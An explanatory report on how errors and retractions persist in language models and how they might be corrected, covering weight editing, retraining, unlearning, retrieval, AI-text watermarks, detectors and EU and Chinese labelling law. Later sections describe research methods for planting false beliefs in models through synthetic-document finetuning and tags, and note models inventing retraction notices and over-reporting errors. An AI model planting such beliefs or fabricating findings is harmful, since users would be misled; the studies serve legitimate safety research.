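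The models still rarely raised false alarms when they read whole papers instead of abstracts, wrongly declaring a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). Some of the 55 included an invented retraction notice with detailed reasons. The low rate isn't much of an achievement, because a model that always answered "no" would raise no false alarms.

The comparison group accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that NISO's recommended title change helps models as well as readers, provided the label is still in the text the model reads.

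Having a model check a paper for mistakes did not make up for a missing label. When Thelwall had the models check ordinary published papers for clear errors in their methods, one of them, Gemma 3, reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers in every journal.

### Editing the weights

The most direct repair is knowledge editing, which changes a fact in the model's weights without retraining the whole model. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) lists the three usual tests of an edit. The edited model should give the new answer, still give it when someone rephrases the question, and retain its unrelated knowledge.

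Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach, called locate-then-edit. To change the drug's dose, a program first finds the layer of the model where the drug's name has the most influence on the answer. At that point, the model represents the name as a list of numbers, *k*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*. The program works out which result, *m*, would make the model answer "5 mg". It then calculates a change to the weights, Δ, so that

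(*W* + Δ) × *k* ≈ *m*

It also tries to keep the results for a sample of other inputs the same. This takes far less computing than retraining.

However, an edit may do little more than link a name to a word. Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on two models. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. Afterwards, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they tended to do the same for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

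After edits with MEMIT, a widely used method, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98% of normal prompts in one dataset, but also to 69% of negated ones. In another dataset, only 6% of negated prompts produced the new answer. Edited models also did badly when asked to judge whether the new statement was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer in 93% of cases but judged the same statement correctly in only 37%. The models in *The Future of Facts*, which learned their updates from ordinary sentences, accepted the new answer as true, but they also accepted the old one.

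Standard tests can make edits look more successful than they are. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual scoring method shows the model the correct words while it generates the answer, which doesn't happen when a user asks a question.

The damage can also grow with the number of edits, and a model may need many. Gracia estimated that one collection of EU law alone contained about 900 serious errors. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to small open models. In three of the five combinations of model and method, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell to the level of guessing. The edits still counted as 100% successful, so a developer who tested only the edited facts wouldn't have noticed the drop.

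Some edited models kept their test scores but became worse at choosing between conflicting documents. Anand gave Qwen2.5 questions about facts that nobody had edited, each with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, it answered 45% correctly. After 1,000 updates with a cautious form of fine-tuning, it answered 47% correctly, although its MMLU score hadn't changed. Real searches rarely return such a set of documents, but the result suggests that editing a model's weights can make its answers from retrieved documents less reliable.

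### Training the model further

Developers can also continue training the model on text that presents the corrected fact in many contexts, instead of changing the model's response to a single name. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) put new facts into stories and trained models to reason with them. Over five batches of updates, performance on the earlier batches declined only modestly, and MMLU scores didn't fall.

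The new training text has to contain the right answer, not just leave out the wrong one. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models received 2,048 further training updates on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and then began their answers with the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers.

Correcting one fact this way can also break others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 432,562 facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The researchers linked facts that shared a person, place or thing. They then fine-tuned four open models to change selected facts and checked linked facts that the models had previously answered correctly. Across about 139,000 checks, roughly 36% of the answers became wrong. The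 errors reached facts up to five links away.

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts share its answer, such as "Paris". In all four models, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a nearby update. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors in other facts than changing a rare one, although this pattern was clear in only one model and noisier in the others. One possible reason is that many facts rely on the same internal pathways as the popular one.

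This complicates corrections, because the errors that most need fixing are often about well-known subjects. However, all the updates in the study were made up, such as making Lyon the capital of France. A true correction might fit better with the rest of the model's knowledge and do less damage, but the study didn't test that. The study also used 150 training questions and answers for each changed fact, which is a lot of repetition.

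The researchers reduced the damage by penalizing changes in the model's answers on a small set of popular facts. In one Qwen model, where errors had spread unusually widely, this lowered the share of linked facts that became wrong from 80% to 68%. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen facts instead lowered it to 75%.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove something from a model without replacing it. Developers typically train the model to make chosen passages less probable, while continuing to train it on other text it should retain. They use this mainly for private, copyrighted or dangerous material.

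Unlearning is less suited to correcting a wrong number. Suppose the correct dose is 5 mg, but a model gives 50 mg with a probability of 80%, 5 mg with 12%, and other doses with 8%. If unlearning removes 50 mg and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the model gives 5 mg 60% of the time and another wrong dose 40% of the time. The developers would still have to train it to give the correct dose.

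Choosing how much to remove is also difficult. If the model unlearns only the exact sentence from the drug page, it may still give the wrong dose in different wording. If it learns to avoid "50 mg" in general, it may give wrong answers about drugs whose correct dose is 50 mg. Unlearning makes more sense for a retracted finding with no correct version, such as the result of a fabricated trial. Even then, the bushfire study suggests that developers should check the model for conclusions people drew from the finding, as well as the finding itself.

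### Supplying the correction with the question

Retrieval avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the weights. A correction can take effect as soon as the search system has the corrected page. If the correction turns out to be wrong, removing the page reverses it. But the correction works only when the search finds the page and the model uses it.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how models respond when a search returns both an outdated fact and the current one. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told the models to treat higher-numbered statements as newer. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8%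 for the larger and newer Qwen3-14B. The two models' 50 wrong answers all repeated the outdated fact.

In a related test, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the retrieved text always included the current fact.

The "current" facts in this test were invented, and the outdated ones often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the newer statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the older one correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have relied on their training rather than on the older statement. But if a model had learned the wrong dose in training, the outdated page would also match what it had learned.

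Clear labels can help. In Gracia's audit, the larger models almost always chose the right version of a legal passage when the prompt labeled one as the original and the other as the correction. Shepard (2026) found in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* that the wording of a correction matters too. The study covered systems that save a model's processed version of a document so the model doesn't have to reread the document for every question. If the document changes, the operator can supply the correction alongside the saved version.

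A small Llama model used such a correction on only about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. Once 512 revisions had accumulated, it used the right one on fewer than 10% of them. It used the right one on over 90% when the correction named the question it answered, as in "the daily dose of this drug is now 5 mg" for a question about the daily dose. But false updates worded this way were nearly as effective, so anyone who can add text to the system could introduce an error the same way.

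### When a model only partly applies a revision

Medical guidelines are harder to update than single facts, because a revision may change one condition and leave the rest in force. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions. The prompt included the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, so the models didn't have to search for anything.

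The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised that the advice had changed in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but included every important part of the revision in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, the small model studied most closely, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the small model's answers and judged 144 incomplete. An incomplete answer may only lack a detail, so it isn't necessarily dangerous, but 61 of the 144 were also clinically wrong.

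Some kinds of revision were more likely to leave outdated advice in the small model's answers. This happened in 10.7% of cases when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6% when it had extended the advice to more patients, and 9.2% when it had restricted the advice to fewer, compared with 3.0% when it had simply added a recommendation. Changes to procedures also left more outdated advice than additions did, after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for differences such as text length. In all of these revisions except additions, part of the old recommendation still applies, so a correct answer has to keep that part and drop the rest.

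Telling the small model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of all answers that contained outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share of complete answers hardly changed, at 59.3%, so the instruction did little to help the model include everything new.

### When the search doesn't check for retractions

Even a model that follows its sources carefully can't warn about a retraction if the sources don't mention it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked five questions for each of 15 retracted papers, starting with an overview of the topic and ending with whether and why the journal had retracted the paper.

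ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do this for any paper. In the topic overviews, SciSpace presented retracted papers without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. The grading was strict, because calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong, and these tools have probably changed since then. But the results show that a tool built to search scientific papers doesn't necessarily check whether they have been retracted.

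*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, a post by the blogger aarontay, looked at why such tools fail to flag retracted papers. AI2 Scholar QA flagged a famous retracted paper but missed a little-known one, possibly because it relied on other papers that discussed the retraction. Undermind flagged only the little-known paper, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. General tools that searched the whole web found the retraction through a Retraction Watch post.

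In other cases, the retraction information was available to the system but missing from its answer. The search page of the research tool scite marked the little-known paper as retracted, but scite's AI assistant gave no warning when aarontay made it use the paper. Users can also bypass the search by uploading a paper. ChatGPT and Gemini summarised an uploaded PDF without a warning even when it had a large "RETRACTED" stamp across the page.

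These failures have a fairly simple remedy, because Retraction Watch's database is free. aarontay recommends that developers check every paper against it and exclude retracted ones by default. If a user needs a retracted paper, perhaps to study the history of a controversy, the software should label it and give the model the retraction notice. For uploaded files, the software can look for a DOI and check it against the database.

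## Can AI-written text be labelled so that dataset builders can find it?

Labels can identify some AI-written text, but most are easy to lose before the text reaches a dataset, and none shows whether the text is correct. EU law now requires AI companies to mark much of what their systems write, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the marks when collecting text for training. If the text has no mark, dataset builders have to rely on detectors, and where AI text is rare, most of the pages a detector flags can be human-written.

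AI-written text can be identified in four main ways. A publisher can declare that AI wrote a text. An AI company can attach signed metadata to its system's output, or watermark the output by making the system choose words in a pattern that software can recognise. A detector estimates from the writing itself whether AI was involved, so it needs no cooperation from the publisher or the AI company.

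| Method | Copying | Conversion to plain text | Paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | lost if the copier omits it | survives if it is in the main text | usually lost | survives if the translator keeps it |
| Signed metadata | depends on the format | HTML tags lost, invisible characters may survive | lost | lost |
| Watermark | survives | survives | much weaker | lost, since all the words change |
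| Detector | still works | still works | may still work if AI did the paraphrasing | less reliable outside English |

### Declarations by publishers

A line such as "written with AI" on the invented drug page would be enough for a dataset builder to find it, provided the extraction program treats the line as part of the article. But the five sites that copied the page could leave the line out.

Many publishers don't declare their use of AI. In a study cited by Visokay and colleagues, Russell and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and found signs of AI in about 9%. They then read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. The detector may have been wrong about a few of the others, but probably not most. No one seems to have audited yet how often publishers label text under the EU rules that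 took effect in August 2026.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, an industry group. Its *Content Credentials* describes how a program collects statements about a file, such as which tool produced it, and adds a digital signature to form a package called a manifest. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so software can check whether the text has changed since it was signed.

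This works best for images and videos, whose files have room for a manifest. For text, the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three places to put it: in the HTML tags of a web page, in a comment block (such as in source code), or in the text itself as invisible characters. A program that extracts only the main text of a web page drops the HTML tags and any manifest in them.

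The invisible characters are called variation selectors. They normally set which of two forms the character before them takes, such as the plain or colourful version of a symbol. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte, so a program can write a manifest as a string of variation selectors and insert it into the text. A 3,000-byte manifest would add 3,000 invisible characters to the drug page, which has about 2,400 visible ones.

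Someone who copies and pastes the whole page copies the manifest too. The manifest is lost if they retype or paraphrase the text, or if a cleaning program deletes invisible characters. A correction also makes the check fail. When the first health site changes 50 mg to 5 mg, the text no longer matches the hash until somebody signs a new manifest.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines these characters. Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several schemes for hiding information in control characters, partly because they can disrupt text search and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design probably avoids these problems. C2PA recommends invisible characters only where nothing else is feasible, according to the software documentation *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*.

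### How a watermark gets into the words

A watermark needs no extra characters, because it consists of the choice of words. Google's SynthID-Text is the system that new proposals usually compare themselves with. It changes the last step of text generation, in which a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) sets out the replacement, a knockout tournament with *m* rounds:

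1. The program calculates a seed from a secret key and the most recent tokens.
2. The seed determines *m* scoring functions, one for each round. In a simple version, each function gives every token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The program draws 2 to the power of *m* candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher score in each pair goes through to the next round. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

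Suppose a model has written "Patients" and gives "usually" a probability of 50%, "often" 30% and "typically" 20%. With two rounds, the program draws four candidates, say "usually", "often", "usually" and "typically". The first function gives "often" a 1 and the other words a 0, so "often" beats the first "usually". The second "usually" ties with "typically", and the program picks "typically" at random. In the second round, the second function gives "typically" a 1 and "often" a 0, so the program writes "typically".

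The scores change from word to word because the recent tokens change. Averaged over many possible keys, each word is chosen as often as the model's probabilities imply. A reader therefore can't see the watermark, and it need not make the text worse.

To look for the watermark, a program with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text. It doesn't need the model or the original question. Words that won their tournaments tend to have higher scores than words that nobody selected this way, and *TextSeal* (2026) measures the difference with

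*z* = (*S* − *N* × μ₀) ÷ (σ₀ × √*N*)

Here *S* is the sum of the scores, *N* is the number of scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in text without a watermark. If the scores work like coin tosses, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, both are 0.5. If 60 out of 100 scores are 1, *z* is 2, and about one in 44 texts without a watermark would score at least that high. If 240 out of 400 are 1, *z* is 4, and the figure is about one in 32,000. A long article can therefore provide much stronger evidence of a watermark than a short paragraph with the same proportion of 1s.

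The tournament also adds a watermark only when the candidate tokens differ. If the model is 97% sure that the next token is "50", all four candidates will be "50" in about 89% of cases, and the scores make no difference. A wrong dose that the model is confident about therefore carries almost no watermark, and most of the watermark is in the surrounding sentences. It will survive when someone corrects the dose, so the corrected page will look just as AI-written to a detector as the faulty one.

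### What paraphrasing does to a watermark

Paraphrasing replaces many of the chosen words and changes the recent tokens that determine the scores. *SAMark* (2026) tested how this affects SynthID-Text, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The detection rate was 99% to 100% on untouched texts, but 23% to 53% after various attacks. In another test, it fell from 23.8% to 10.4% as the attacks got stronger. The study proposes a competing watermark, so there was an incentive to choose attacks that its own method survives, but any watermark based on individual words is vulnerable to paraphrasing.

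A threshold that works in a laboratory may also be too loose for the web. If 1% of unmarked pages exceed it, searching the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would produce up to about 21 million false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the paraphrased text.

A dataset builder also needs each company's secret key, or access to its detection service, to detect that company's watermark. People who run an open model on their own computers control the program that picks the words, so they can leave the watermark out.

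### Detectors

A detector can examine any text, with or without a mark. The two web studies described earlier used a detector made by Pangram and trained on examples of human and AI writing. It scores each page from 0 to 1, and Pew Research Center counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as showing signs of AI.

Pew checked about 62,000 of its pages with Pangram's commercial detector, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. Much of this agreement is expected by chance, because most pages are human-written and two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most of them. Pew also reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.61. Together, the figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 90% of the pages.

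How far a dataset builder can trust a flag depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of human-written ones (its specificity). The table shows what happens with 10,000 pages:

| | 25% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written pages | 2,500 | 100 |
| AI-written pages flagged | 2,250 | 90 |
| Human-written pages flagged | 150 | 198 |
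| Share of flagged pages that are AI-written | 94% | 31% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many human-written pages that even a 2% error rate produces more false alarms than there are AI-written pages. If a builder filtered an archive from 2019 this way, almost all the discarded pages would be human-written.

A detector's error rate on the web depends on the type of page. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open detector to flag 1% of a set of human-written texts. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. The detector caught 72% of the AI-written texts in a large English test set but only 36% of those in other languages. If those rates held today, only about 39% of the flagged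 mixed-language pages would contain AI text.

### How the October 2026 web study corrects for detector errors

For a large sample, researchers can estimate the true share of AI text even though they can't be sure about any one page. The flagged share consists of AI pages that the detector caught and human pages that it wrongly flagged. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

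In the first column of the table, the detector flags 2,400 pages, or 24%. The formula gives (0.24 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 25%, the correct answer.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version. They estimated the false-alarm rate on 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021, when the web contained very little AI text, so almost every flag had to be a mistake. To check this, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged only two. To estimate sensitivity, they used collections of texts with known authorship and left out those that resembled the detector's training data. Including them would have overstated the detector's sensitivity and lowered the estimated share of AI text by roughly 20%.

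A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the share of AI text together. It used different false-alarm rates for different languages, text lengths and types of website, and allowed both kinds of error rate to change once after 2021. Finally, the researchers weighted the results by the number of pages of each type on the web.

The weakest part of the estimate is the detector's sensitivity on recent web pages, because nobody knows for certain which of them are AI-written. If text from newer models has become much harder to detect, the study will have underestimated the share of AI-written pages. On web pages, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged AI text hardly more often than human text, so the estimate depends mainly on Pangram's detector.

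The correction also gives only a total, so a dataset builder who knows that 25% of a corpus is AI-written still doesn't know which documents to remove. The same problem arises when someone judges a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. Its author denies using AI.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the text those systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-written. Businesses and organisations must also visibly label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

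Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December to introduce the marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). It didn't postpone the publishers' duty (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

The exceptions cover a lot of text that ends up in training data. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exclude source code, very short outputs, grammar corrections and AI translations from the marking duty, but not summaries or substantial rewrites. A company could therefore have AI translate the drug page into ten languages without having to mark any of the translations.

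Publishers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, not just the spelling. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantial changes after the review. The drug page concerns public health, so a business that published it without such a review would have to label it.

A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 gives companies a way to show that they comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that signatories have to use signed metadata and an invisible watermark, while keeping logs or fingerprints of outputs is optional. The law firm PLMJ says that a single mark is enough for free-form text, which can't easily carry metadata. Signatories also have to offer free detection tools, which must work together by 2 February 2027 so that users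 don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

### What Chinese law requires

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on AI-generated text that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in file metadata. Unlike the EU rules, they also require online platforms to look for the hidden label and to warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A service can leave out the visible label if a user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the content.

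### Does anyone have to keep the labels for training?

Neither law requires a dataset builder to keep the marks. The European Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms, search engines and others who distribute content to preserve them. Reed Smith notes that publishers should take measures, such as contracts with their partners, to keep labels visible further along the distribution chain. But a publisher usually has no contract with the operator of a crawler that copies its pages.

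Signatories to the code of practice promise to keep existing metadata when their AI system turns someone's content into a new output, for example when a user asks it to edit a marked document. They make no explicit promise about collecting documents for a training corpus. China's measures prohibit the malicious removal of labels, but a dataset builder who extracts plain text from web pages loses the metadata without intending to deceive.

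It is also unclear whether text that AI companies generate for training needs a mark. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) criticised the EU rules for leaving this open. Later guidelines exempt output that passes only between machines and that no person sees. This might cover some training data, but probably not a dataset that people can download and read. Schmitt and colleagues worry that a model could learn the watermark, and suggest giving developers a second version of the data without it. This would help train the model, but would remove information that a later user of the dataset might need.

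### Why AI-written doesn't mean wrong

Even a perfect label would show only where a text came from, not whether it is accurate. A dataset builder who removes all AI-written pages discards the corrected drug page along with the wrong ones, but keeps a blog post whose human author copied the wrong dose.

Suppose a dataset has 2,500 AI-written pages and 7,500 human-written pages, and 3% of each group contain a serious error. Removing the AI-written pages discards 75 faulty pages and 2,425 sound ones. The remaining pages include 225 faulty ones, so the error rate is still 3%. If 6% of the AI-written pages were faulty instead, removing them would lower the overall error rate from 3.75% to 3%, but the builder would still lose 2,350 sound pages and keep 225 faulty ones.

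Removing AI-written pages from a dataset therefore improves its accuracy only if those pages are wrong more often than human-written ones. The study of the web by Stanford, Imperial College and the Internet Archive found no measurable rise in false statements as AI text spread. Some builders may have other reasons to limit AI text, such as keeping the writing varied. Builders who want to remove errors would do better to look for corrections and retractions, or to check individual claims.

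The objection is weaker for labels that publishers add under EU law, because a publisher can leave the label off if a qualified person has checked the facts. If publishers follow the rule, a label on a health page will often mean that no qualified person has checked it. A dataset builder could then check the labelled pages first without assuming that they are wrong. A missing label is less informative, since the publisher may have reviewed the text, written it without AI, or ignored the law.

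Knowing where text came from also helps builders count sources. Six pages that give the dose as 50 mg could all come from one answer by one model, and a builder who knows this can count them as one source instead of six independent confirmations. This matters especially for rare facts, where a few AI-written pages can outnumber the human-written ones, as in the Google Research example where later models never recover from the first model's guess.

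### Finding everything a faulty model wrote

The best reason to record a text's origin is to be able to find a model's output if the model later turns out to be faulty. Suppose a company discovers that one version of its model confused two drugs and gave the wrong dose for both. A corpus contains 1,000 pages about these drugs, and that version wrote 120 of them. If the dataset builder can identify the 120 pages, a pharmacist can check those instead of all 1,000, and the builder doesn't have to discard the model's pages on other subjects. Wikipedia's rule on presumptive removal is less selective and lets volunteers undo a person's AI-written edits without checking each one.

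To find text from a model version with a known error, dataset builders need a mark that identifies the version. A general detector estimates only whether AI was involved. The EU code requires metadata to record only that AI generated or changed the content, and further details are optional. *MirrorMark* (2026) calls SynthID-Text a zero-bit watermark, meaning that a program can detect it but can't read a message from it. A company could use a different key for each version, or switch to a multi-bit watermark, which can encode a message such as a version number.

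A log of outputs would be even more precise. It can show that a passage came from a particular system, according to the law-news site Mondaq's account of an earlier draft of the code. If the company keeps the text of its outputs, it can search them for the wrong dose and then look for those passages on the web or in a corpus. This finds word-for-word copies even after the metadata is gone, but not paraphrases. However, the log could contain users' private conversations, and the European Commission's guidelines require marking and detection systems to process as little personal data as possible.

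## Does a label on a training document change what the model learns from it?

A warning label on a document changes little about what a model learns from it. When researchers trained a model on documents that opened by stating they were false, it still answered as if the plausible claims in them were true. In other experiments, models learned more from a source that had proved reliable, but those tests used artificial data. Nobody seems to have run such a test with real retraction notices.

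A dataset builder can use a label to decide which documents to remove or replace before training. This works whether or not the model can process the label, because the model is never trained on the faulty text. If the builder leaves the labeled document in, the result depends on how the label affects training. Gracia's test of dated labels doesn't show this effect, because the labels were in the prompt and not in the training text.

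### How researchers plant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested ways of making a model treat a false fact as true, which safety researchers sometimes need for experiments. The most effective was synthetic document finetuning, which continues a finished model's training on AI-written documents:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
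2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far such a fact had spread, the researchers asked about it directly and also set related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They used 24 false facts in four classes:

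| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | enough to see the mistake on inspection |
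| Egregious | gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science that rules it out |

The wrong dose on the invented drug page would belong with the plausible facts, since 50 mg is a normal dose for many drugs.

### Documents that open with a warning

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every synthetic document. The short version said that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts, and another labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

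The warnings made the model learn the egregious facts less strongly but had little or no effect on the other three classes. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warning and identified them as false. The experiments don't show whether it failed to use this ability during training or recognised the documents as false and learned their claims anyway.

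The training objective may be part of the reason. A document with a warning at the top still contains 450°F, so the model is trained to predict 450°F either way.

One method did work, which was to train the model on chats instead of documents and begin each chat by telling it that a set of facts was false but that it must pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false facts in any of the four classes. They think training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't look inside the model to check.

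The method needed both the instruction to pretend and the chat format. A plain warning in chats weakened only the egregious facts. Placing the instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked the egregious facts completely but the others only partly. The method would therefore be hard to use on a web corpus, because a builder would have to turn each faulty page into a conversation.

The apparent credibility of a document's sources made little difference either. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model accepted the false facts equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer, so the cause is unclear.

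A label did affect when the model brought up a fact. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put the same neutral marker at the start of every synthetic document and didn't train the model to predict the marker. With the marker, the model mentioned the planted fact less often in unrelated conversations but accepted it about as readily when asked. A developer who saw the model mention an error less often could wrongly conclude that the label had made the model reject it.

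### Learning which source to trust

Better evidence for labels comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The source labels were two random strings of six characters. These had no prior meaning, so the model had to learn what each one meant from the data, in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers gave famous people made-up names and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on two kinds of text. Definitions said who each name referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers used only the made-up names, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Definitions with the first label always matched the answers, while those with the second never did, so a definition might say that "abc" was Socrates when the answers about "abc" described somebody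 else. Only the definitions with the first label could therefore help the model predict answers.

In the second stage, the model read definitions of new names, each with one of the two labels, but no questions or answers about them. The researchers then asked about the new names without showing either label. The model answered better about names whose definitions had carried the reliable label. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly who a name stood for.

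The second stage did not reward the model for treating the two labels differently, so the model must have learned to do so in the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source.

The effect of the labels also depended on how reliable they had been. The model ignored them when each was right half the time, and their effect grew as they became more consistent. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. If real models behave like this, an unmarked error in a good journal could do more harm than the same error on an obscure website.

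One reason for caution is that, on the direct questions, the model did even better with a third label that first appeared in the second stage, and the researchers can't explain why. The effect also disappeared when the famous person's name didn't come last in the definition. The researchers point out that all their datasets were toy ones.

A small side experiment omitted the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as labels. The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked who a name stood for, but not when asked about facts such as where the person had lived. The plain meaning of a label may therefore have a limited effect even without the first stage.

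### A label learned from thousands of facts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested on a larger scale whether a label's meaning carries over to new facts. They finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the document's fact. After finetuning, they put a new false fact in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the tag as its source.

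The original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. The model also gave them up more readily when challenged than a model trained on a single fact.

Unlike a warning, this tag taught the model to accept a claim, and it was present when the model answered. But the experiment shows that a model can learn what a tag means from many examples and apply that meaning to claims it has never seen.

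The model could also still mostly tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while models trained on a single planted fact without a tag lost much of that ability. The tag may have kept the falsehoods somewhat separate from the model's other knowledge. The ordinary untagged answers that the researchers added to the training data may also have helped.

### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

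All of these experiments started with a pretrained model, except for a toy version of the two-stage test. In pretraining, researchers have mostly tested labels that describe a text's source or quality.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way needed 33% less data than an ordinary one to reach the same average test score.

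Random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as all pages from the same site had the same string. The labels evidently helped by showing which pages belonged together, not by identifying the source as Wikipedia, for example. But if the address was present throughout training, the average score on questions without an address fell from 55.7 to 50.3.

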